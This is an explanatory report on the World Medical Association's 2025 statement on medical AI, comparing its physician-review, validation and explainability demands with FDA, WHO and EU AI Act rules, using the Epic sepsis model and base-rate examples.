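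The clause on incident reporting also mentions only physicians, although a nurse or radiographer may be the first to notice a fault. Marcus Schabacker, who heads the American patient-safety organisation ECRI, spoke about a further problem at a conference in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he wants hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who can override it immediately, who can suspend it across a unit and who decides when it is safe to use again. The WMA assigns only the power to override.

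### Why test a tool locally?

Suppose a tool flags 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). A developer tests it in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease. A general practice then buys the tool, but only 1% of its patients have the disease.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic | General practice |
|---|---|---|
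| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | About 8% |

The software is the same in both places, but in the general practice 11 out of 12 alarms are false. Staff who learn this may start to ignore every alarm. For half the alarms to be correct again, with the same sensitivity, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

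Sensitivity may also fall, because patients in specialist clinics often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. But even if it didn't, the WMA's demand for "consistent performance" would not protect the practice, because the developer could truthfully report 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both settings. A buyer should ask what share of the tool's alarms would be correct among its own patients.

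### An alarm for sepsis

Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health records, built a model that predicts sepsis. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals later adopted the model.

Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 stays. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

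The researchers also calculated how often the model scored a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. Epic had reported between 76% and 83%, but the Michigan figure was 63%. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of when sepsis begins, which is another reason for a hospital to run its own test.

COVID-19 then showed how quickly performance drift, a change in a system's accuracy after deployment, can become a practical problem. A second study compared 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and after their first COVID-19 cases. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, and the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The study didn't check whether the alerts were right, and some of the increase may have been justified because the patients were sicker.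 Even so, nurses at Michigan were receiving so many alerts that the hospital switched them off in April 2020.

A hospital can count alerts every day at almost no cost, without knowing which patients have sepsis. Staff can use the count to spot a sudden increase in alerts like this one, but not to tell whether the model has slowly begun to miss more cases. To detect that, someone has to review patients the software did not flag.

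An average can also hide poor results in particular groups. When Lyons and colleagues tested Epic's model at nine hospitals in one American network, the measure that was 63% in Michigan ranged from 55% to 73%. It tended to be lower at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In 2022, Epic overhauled the model and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before use.

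The WMA asks for special attention to groups poorly represented in the training data, but one hospital may have too few such patients to measure a tool's accuracy for them reliably. In a test on 1,000 patients, a minority that makes up 5% would contribute 50 people, and if 10% of them had the disease, there would be five cases. A tool that found three of the five would have a measured sensitivity of 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A serious bias audit therefore usually needs data from many hospitals.

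### How much explanation does a tool need?

The WMA wants explainability to increase with a system's clinical risk and autonomy. Software that suggests the length of an appointment could be fairly opaque, while software that adjusts chemotherapy by itself should be able to show how it reached its decisions. If full explainability is impossible for a life-and-death decision, the WMA asks for additional safeguards but does not forbid the tool.

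A good argument for this rule comes from a model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, which predicted which patients with pneumonia would die. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the hospital records because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent home some of the patients in most danger. The researchers found the pattern because they could read the model, whereas testing it on more records of the same kind would only have confirmed the pattern.

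The philosopher Alex John London takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. London argues that patients need good evidence that a treatment works more than they need a theory of why it does, and that the same applies to AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) add that current explanations are unreliable for individual cases. A heat map, for example, shows which part of an X-ray influenced the software, but not how the software interpreted it. They recommend rigorous validation instead.

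The trial by Jabbour and colleagues, cited earlier, also tested whether explaining an AI's advice with heat maps helps clinicians. Without AI, the 457 clinicians correctly diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure 73% of the time. Advice from a sound model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heat maps. The small benefit of the heat maps against biased advice could easily be due to chance.

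Explanations therefore seem more useful to the people who build and test a tool than to a clinician with one patient and little time. Caruana's team found the asthma rule while studying the whole model, whereas Jabbour's clinicians looked at one case after another. The WMA's principle that explainability should rise with risk and autonomy is sound, but it would protect patients better if the strength of the clinical evidence also had to rise with them.

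### How do US rules compare?

American rules treat explanation partly as an alternative to official review. Under a 2016 law, some software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's interpretation. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software must meet four criteria to qualify:

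- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe their data well enough for professionals to judge whether it represents their own patients, and disclose any groups in which the software is untested or performs unevenly. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions cannot meet this criterion, because users have too little time to check it and automation bias gets worse under pressure. A tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure and smoking can therefore avoid review, but the FDA would regulate it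 as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The WMA would require both explanation and validation, whereas US law exempts a tool from FDA review if it explains its recommendations. The exemption relies heavily on professionals to catch mistakes, and the experiments discussed earlier suggest that they miss at least half of them. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its policy on tools that offer a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not define "clinically appropriate" or explain how AI products could meet the criteria.

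Software that does count as a device faces stricter rules, especially before sale. However, manufacturers can agree some later changes with the FDA in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which lets them make the updates it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). This suits the WMA's demand for regular updates better than a new review each time would.

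Other parts of the US system are unfinished. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. It was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency hoped to finalise it within 12 months. On 7 January 2026, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Three weeks later, the FDA's reissued guidance on decision support still referred readers to the withdrawn document.

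Generative AI raises the hardest questions, because nobody can test every answer a chatbot might give. In the August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) also considered rating risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting alone, and by the consequences of an error. This resembles the WMA's rule on explainability, but according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would use the rating to decide how much evidence and monitoring a product needs. The FDA has not yet said how much each level of risk would require.

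The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) reports that the agency does not think every product will need a prospective clinical study. The WMA, by contrast, wants real-world validation before wide use as well as monitoring. Accepting more uncertainty before sale would be reasonable only if monitoring found problems quickly and the FDA could then act. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* suggests that the agency may need new legal powers to carry out its ideas for control after sale.

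Another difficulty is that a medical chatbot may run on another company's foundation model, and updates to that model can change the chatbot's answers. The FDA would evaluate the finished product, not the foundation model alone, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. The agency has asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to such updates.

The FDA is now paying for a better way to monitor AI devices. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure their performance in real use and what should trigger a reassessment (Crowell & Moring, *FDA seeks input on real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices*, 2025). On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor the devices. Participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test some devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will show the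 results, according to 康's *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (2026). The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the project will probably cover only a fraction. Hospitals with good data systems may also be the most likely to join, although drift could be worse at other hospitals.

In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate reports of individual AI errors. This gives American clinicians somewhere to send a report, which the WMA's clause on incidents does not provide.

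### What does the World Health Organization ask for?

The World Health Organization (WHO) shares most of the WMA's principles but is more specific about evidence. In *Regulatory Considerations on Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2023), it recommends testing a system on data independent of the data used to develop it, and matching the clinical evidence to the risk. Randomised trials may be appropriate for the riskiest tools, and prospective studies in real use may be enough for others. By that standard, the Swedish mammography trial is the kind of evidence a high-risk tool should have. The WHO also suggests monitoring high-risk systems more closely after deployment.

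The WHO's 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle text, images and other data, largely fills the gap in the WMA's audit clause by specifying who should act, who should check and what they should report. The WHO wants governments to require independent audits once such a model is in large-scale use. The auditors should publish their findings, broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Like the WMA's statement, the guidance is only advice, but the WHO addresses it to governments, which could turn it into law.

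The WHO's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) acknowledges a possible trade-off between explainability and accuracy. The WMA accepts that some systems are opaque but does not discuss whether a hospital should choose an opaque tool over a less accurate one that can be explained.

### Could a poorly resourced hospital comply?

A district hospital that wants to measure a tool's sensitivity to within ten percentage points either way needs roughly 35 patients with the disease, if the true figure is about 90%. To find them, it would have to examine about 350 people at 10% prevalence, or about 3,500 at 1%. Many such hospitals want AI because they have no specialist, and at five minutes per person, the larger test would take a specialist around 290 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work.

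Taken literally, the WMA's demands would keep many poor hospitals from using AI, or push them into signing forms for tests they had not done. Wealthier hospitals would struggle too if they had to test dozens of tools. The WMA asks for AI that responds to local resource constraints and for help with AI education in poorer countries, but it does not ask anyone to pay for validation or share the results.

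Sharing the work would be more realistic. A health ministry or university could test a tool at several typical hospitals and publish the results by type of patient. Each hospital would then only need to estimate how common the disease is among its own patients, run a short trial of the workflow and count alarms. The Penda Health study in Nairobi shows that large evaluations are possible in poorer countries, though OpenAI supported that one.

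A hospital with no alternative to the tool might reasonably accept weaker evidence than a hospital with ten radiologists, but it should still know how often the tool falsely reassures patients.

### What does the environmental clause ask?

The environmental clause sets no measure, so a hospital has to decide for itself what matters. The electricity for a text-based tool is probably a small part of a hospital's footprint. Google estimated in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, an AI tool producing 400 short texts a day for a clinic would use about 35 kilowatt-hours a year. Heye and colleagues (2020) found that a single MRI examination at a Swiss hospital used about 20 kilowatt-hours.

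Google's figure excludes training the model, and software that records whole consultations or works in many steps would use more energy. But the tests and treatments that AI leads doctors to order could matter more than the computing. If each of the 99 false alarms in the general practice led to an MRI scan, the scans would use nearly 2,000 kilowatt-hours, more than 50 times the clinic's yearly total for text. A tool that prevented unnecessary scans could save far more energy than it used. Hospitals could therefore follow the clause more usefully by counting extra and avoided tests during validation and asking suppliers how much energy each use requires.

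## Does the statement bind anyone, and has it changed anything?

No clause in the 2025 statement is legally binding, so a hospital that ignores the environmental clause, for example, breaks no law by doing so. The World Medical Association (WMA) cannot fine a hospital, suspend a physician or take a product off the market. The statement mentions sanctions only once, for misuse of patients' or clinicians' data, and the WMA would leave others to impose them. In its press release, the WMA described the text as ethical principles "to guide" the use of AI.

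The "must" in the physician-in-the-loop rule is therefore a moral demand until somebody with legal power adopts it, and the WMA did not directly ask anyone to do so. Its recommendations to medical associations include promoting AI literacy, taking part in governance and upholding ethical standards, but not writing the rule into their codes of conduct.

### How a WMA policy can gain force

The WMA's strongest precedent is the Declaration of Helsinki, its 1964 policy on medical research involving people. When the WMA adopted the declaration, it was no more binding than the AI statement, but it has since gained force.

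One way a World Medical Association document can come to bind physicians is through national codes of ethics. The German Medical Association's model code tells physicians who do research on people to observe the Declaration of Helsinki. Germany's state medical chambers base their own codes on the model, and they can discipline physicians who break them.

This works only where a medical association has disciplinary power. Many are voluntary bodies that have no power over a physician's licence, and governments can weaken the others. The WMA's April 2026 activity report describes how Hungary ended compulsory membership of the Hungarian Medical Chamber and moved ethical oversight to a body under government control. At a meeting in Budapest in January 2026, the interior minister offered to let the chamber set up an ethics committee again. The WMA replied that compulsory membership should return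 too, presumably because a physician could otherwise avoid the committee by leaving the chamber.

Courts can also use a WMA text as evidence. In *Abdullahi v. Pfizer* (2009), Nigerian families sued the drug company, alleging that it had tested an antibiotic on children with meningitis in 1996 without informed consent. A US appeals court allowed their claims to proceed. It accepted that the WMA's Declaration of Helsinki was not binding, but relied on it, along with treaties and national laws, as evidence that international law prohibits experiments on people without their consent.

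Legislators and regulators can go further and refer to the Declaration of Helsinki in their own rules. A 2005 European Union directive required clinical trials of medicines to follow the 1996 version, although the WMA had revised it in 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) referred to the 1989 version in its rules on foreign trials until 2008. It then replaced the declaration with good clinical practice, a set of international standards for running trials, partly because the WMA could change the declaration without the agency's agreement.

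### Why the AI statement may not follow Helsinki

The Declaration of Helsinki became effective largely because research has points at which someone can stop it. In 1975 the WMA added that an independent committee should consider each research protocol and that journals should not publish research that breaks the declaration's principles. Routine care has no such checkpoints. When ward staff act on a sepsis alert, nobody outside the hospital checks whether a physician reviewed it first.

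The Declaration of Helsinki mainly restrains physicians for the benefit of the people they study, so a parliament can adopt it without seeming to favour a profession. The statement's physician-in-the-loop rule, by contrast, gives physicians authority over machines and, in practice, over nurses and pharmacists who use them. Those professions would have good reason to oppose writing it into national law.

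In 1964 few countries had detailed rules on medical research, so the Declaration of Helsinki filled a gap. Medical AI, by contrast, already has regulators and, in Europe, a long statute. Many of the AI statement's duties also fall on developers, hospitals and insurers, which medical associations cannot discipline. Phrases such as "where feasible" would give a court little to enforce.

The research clause is an exception because it applies the Declaration of Helsinki. If a hospital's silent trial of sepsis software counts as research under national law, an ethics committee will probably have to review it, whether or not the hospital has heard of the AI statement. But according to the activity report, the WMA and the Standing Committee of European Doctors held a policy briefing on proposals, such as the EU's Biotech Act, that they feared could weaken safeguards in clinical trials.

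It may also be too early to judge the AI statement, which is only 14 months old. The WMA took 11 years to add the provisions on committees and journals to the Declaration of Helsinki.

### What has happened since Porto?

The activity report for November 2025 to March 2026 lists several contacts about AI. A researcher at Ghent University invited the WMA to take part in a study of physicians' awareness of gender bias in AI, and the WMA passed the invitation to its members. The Ethiopian Medical Association asked for help finding a keynote speaker for a conference on AI, and the WMA's technology working group recommended Jacob Mathew, one of its webinar hosts.

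The most important contact concerned a conference in Madrid in May 2026, which the Spanish health ministry and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) organised to develop an action plan for introducing AI into health care. Julia Tainijoki, the WMA's senior medical advisor, contributed to the draft at a preparatory meeting in March. This gave the WMA access to people who write national policy, but the activity report does not describe what she proposed or whether the draft included physician review. None of these contacts amounts to a government, regulator or hospital adopting the statement.

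Poland shows why uptake is hard to measure. Its medical chamber, the Naczelna Izba Lekarska, told members about the new rule in *Sprawozdanie z posiedzenia ZO WMA 2025* (2025), a report on the Porto meeting. The report used the English phrase "physician-in-the-loop" and explained that a physician must always make the final clinical decision. But Polish physicians already had a similar rule in their revised Code of Medical Ethics, in force since January 2025. The code allows them to use AI in diagnosis and treatment if they inform the patient, obtain consent and use certified software. It leaves the final decision to the physician, and the chamber's courts can discipline physicians who break the code.

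The Polish code has stricter consent rules than the WMA's statement and came nine months earlier. A Polish physician who now reviews an AI's diagnosis before acting on it may be following the national code rather than the WMA's statement.

### The debate at the World Health Assembly

The WMA made its most prominent attempt to use its policy at the World Health Assembly on 23 May 2026, when it delivered the five health professions' joint statement. That statement includes the broader demand that licensed health professionals keep final clinical authority.

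Governments mostly raised other issues, according to a summary of the debate by the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists (PHM, 2026). Burkina Faso described problems with connectivity and cybersecurity, South Korea wanted tools that work offline on remote islands, and Zambia wanted AI governance that was consistent worldwide but adaptable to local conditions. Poland came closest to the professions' position by supporting "meaningful human oversight". The summary mentions no government that asked for a physician to review AI outputs, but it condenses each speech into a sentence or two.

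The committee then "noted" the report under discussion, WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards* (2026), meaning that it acknowledged the report without adopting any rule. The report covers data quality, ethics, and ways to test and compare AI systems, but not who should review an AI system's output.

The World Health Assembly addressed AI in a resolution on teleradiology, in which a specialist reads scans sent from elsewhere. WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture* reports that the resolution emphasises the need for "clinical oversight" as AI becomes more common in radiology. This is compatible with the WMA's rule but much less specific, since the oversight could come from a radiographer or from a radiologist who checks only a sample of scans. According to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions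 of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the resolution also calls for safe deployment and ethical governance of AI tools, but none of the Assembly's resolutions that week was binding.

A better opportunity comes in 2027, when the WHO is due to present a draft strategy on digital health for 2028 to 2033. Governments will discuss it first in the WHO's Executive Board and then at the next Assembly. If the strategy calls for human review of AI outputs, the WMA could reasonably claim some influence, particularly if the wording resembles the professions' joint statement.

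### Influence or parallel development?

Similar wording is weak evidence that the WMA influenced anyone, because the American Medical Association (AMA) held similar views first and a former AMA president, Jack Resneck Jr., chairs the WMA's Council. American physicians had already been using the term "augmented intelligence" for eight years when the ACP and five other American organisations issued their joint statement on it in October 2026.

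Direct citations would be stronger evidence, but they also need careful interpretation. The health professions' February statement to the WHO cited the WMA's AI policy, but the World Health Professions Alliance's *EB158 Individual Statement* notes that the WMA delivered it on the alliance's behalf. The WMA was therefore largely citing itself, although the other four professions did agree to the reference.

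The best sign of influence would be another organisation adopting one of the statement's distinctive ideas, such as review of every output by a licensed physician or "consent for governance". So far the WMA has often used broader language in public. In her farewell speech in Rotterdam, *Valedictory Speech by Dr Jacqueline Kitulu* (2026), the outgoing president said that AI could not replace the relationship between a patient and "a trusted health professional". She did not mention the AI statement, although a farewell speech would not be expected to list policies.

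### How does the EU AI Act compare?

The European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this category covers nearly all AI medical devices. The main exceptions are some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

The Act divides the duty between developers and users. Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

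| Question | WMA's 2025 statement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the AI? | A licensed physician | A competent and trained person of any profession |
| Must someone review every output? | Yes, on the strict reading | No, but someone must be able to intervene |
| Which tools does it cover? | All AI in medicine, with looser rules for administration and education | High-risk systems, including most AI medical devices |
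| What must reviewers have? | AI literacy and practice without AI | Competence, training, authority and support |
| What is the penalty? | None | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Act requires less review of individual outputs than the WMA does. Under the Act, a trained nurse could oversee a sepsis alarm, and a company could sell software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself if staff could monitor it and step in. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, but it does not require even one person to make a similar check for medical devices. The Act also does not treat ordinary note-taking software that is not a medical device as high-risk, whereas the WMA counts drafted notes as clinical content.

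The Act is stronger, however, on the conditions for good oversight. A hospital that made one physician approve thousands of outputs a day could satisfy the WMA's definition, but it might break the Act's duty to give that physician the necessary support. Regulators and courts will have to decide how much support is necessary. They may also find it harder to punish public hospitals, because each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined.

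The Act does not specify which profession must oversee medical AI, but it leaves other duties under national law in place. A member state could therefore require a physician to oversee diagnostic tools while letting nurses oversee others. For the WMA's European members, persuading national parliaments and medical chambers to do this is probably more realistic than changing the Act.

### When will the EU's duties apply?

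The oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to start on 2 August 2027, but the EU postponed them in a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The new dates, set out in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are:

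- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices
- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage and for pricing health insurance

A device already on the market when the oversight duties begin will generally be exempt until its manufacturer significantly changes its design. Patients may therefore still encounter exempt devices well after 2028.

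The device industry wanted a bigger change. MedTech Europe (2026), its trade association, had argued for applying the AI requirements only through the EU's existing medical device laws, so that companies would not have to comply with two sets of rules. Manufacturers of machinery won an exemption of this kind, but medical device manufacturers did not. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates that the machinery exemption could save a typical small company up to €600,000 in its first year.

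The industry may still succeed. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate proposal to make device law the main regime for medical AI. Legislators could preserve the human oversight duty by copying it into device law, but its wording could change. The same article reports that AI features which only assist users will not automatically count as high-risk safety components. The WMA similarly describes good medical AI as a tool that assists a professional, so developers might use that description to argue for lighter regulation. Their case would be weak if a fault in the feature could harm a patient.

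### What did the WMA add in Rotterdam?

In October 2026 the World Medical Association adopted a statement on false health information that directly addresses companies running chatbots and other conversational AI. That makes it relevant to the symptom chatbot discussed earlier, which the physician-in-the-loop rule may not cover.

The WMA writes in the new statement that these companies bear "significant responsibility" for limiting false health information. It asks them to monitor content more closely, use more verified health information and change algorithms that spread false claims. It also wants national health authorities to press social media platforms to disclose when AI generated their content, and to explore legal action against platforms that do not comply. The definition of false health information does not depend on intent, so it covers a made-up drug dose from a chatbot as well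 as a deliberate lie about a vaccine.

The statement only partly fills the gap because the WMA wrote it mainly with social media in mind. A platform can remove a false post or show it to fewer people, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user, who may act on it within minutes. A chatbot can also give dangerous advice without stating anything false. If a man with chest pain asks about likely causes, the chatbot might correctly say that muscle strain is a common cause and suggest rest, when he needs an ambulance. The WMA does not ask companies to test for such failures, direct users to urgent care or name a clinician responsible for the product.

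The WMA advises companies to promote verified information from "recognised medical and institutional sources", but it also warns that official and governmental sources can spread false health information. It does not explain what a chatbot should do when a health ministry and the medical profession disagree.

In the Rotterdam statement, the WMA asks medical associations to ensure that licensing boards can discipline health professionals who intentionally spread false health information. Its Porto statement on AI includes no similar request, so a board that wanted to discipline a physician for approving AI outputs without reading them would have to rely on its existing rules.
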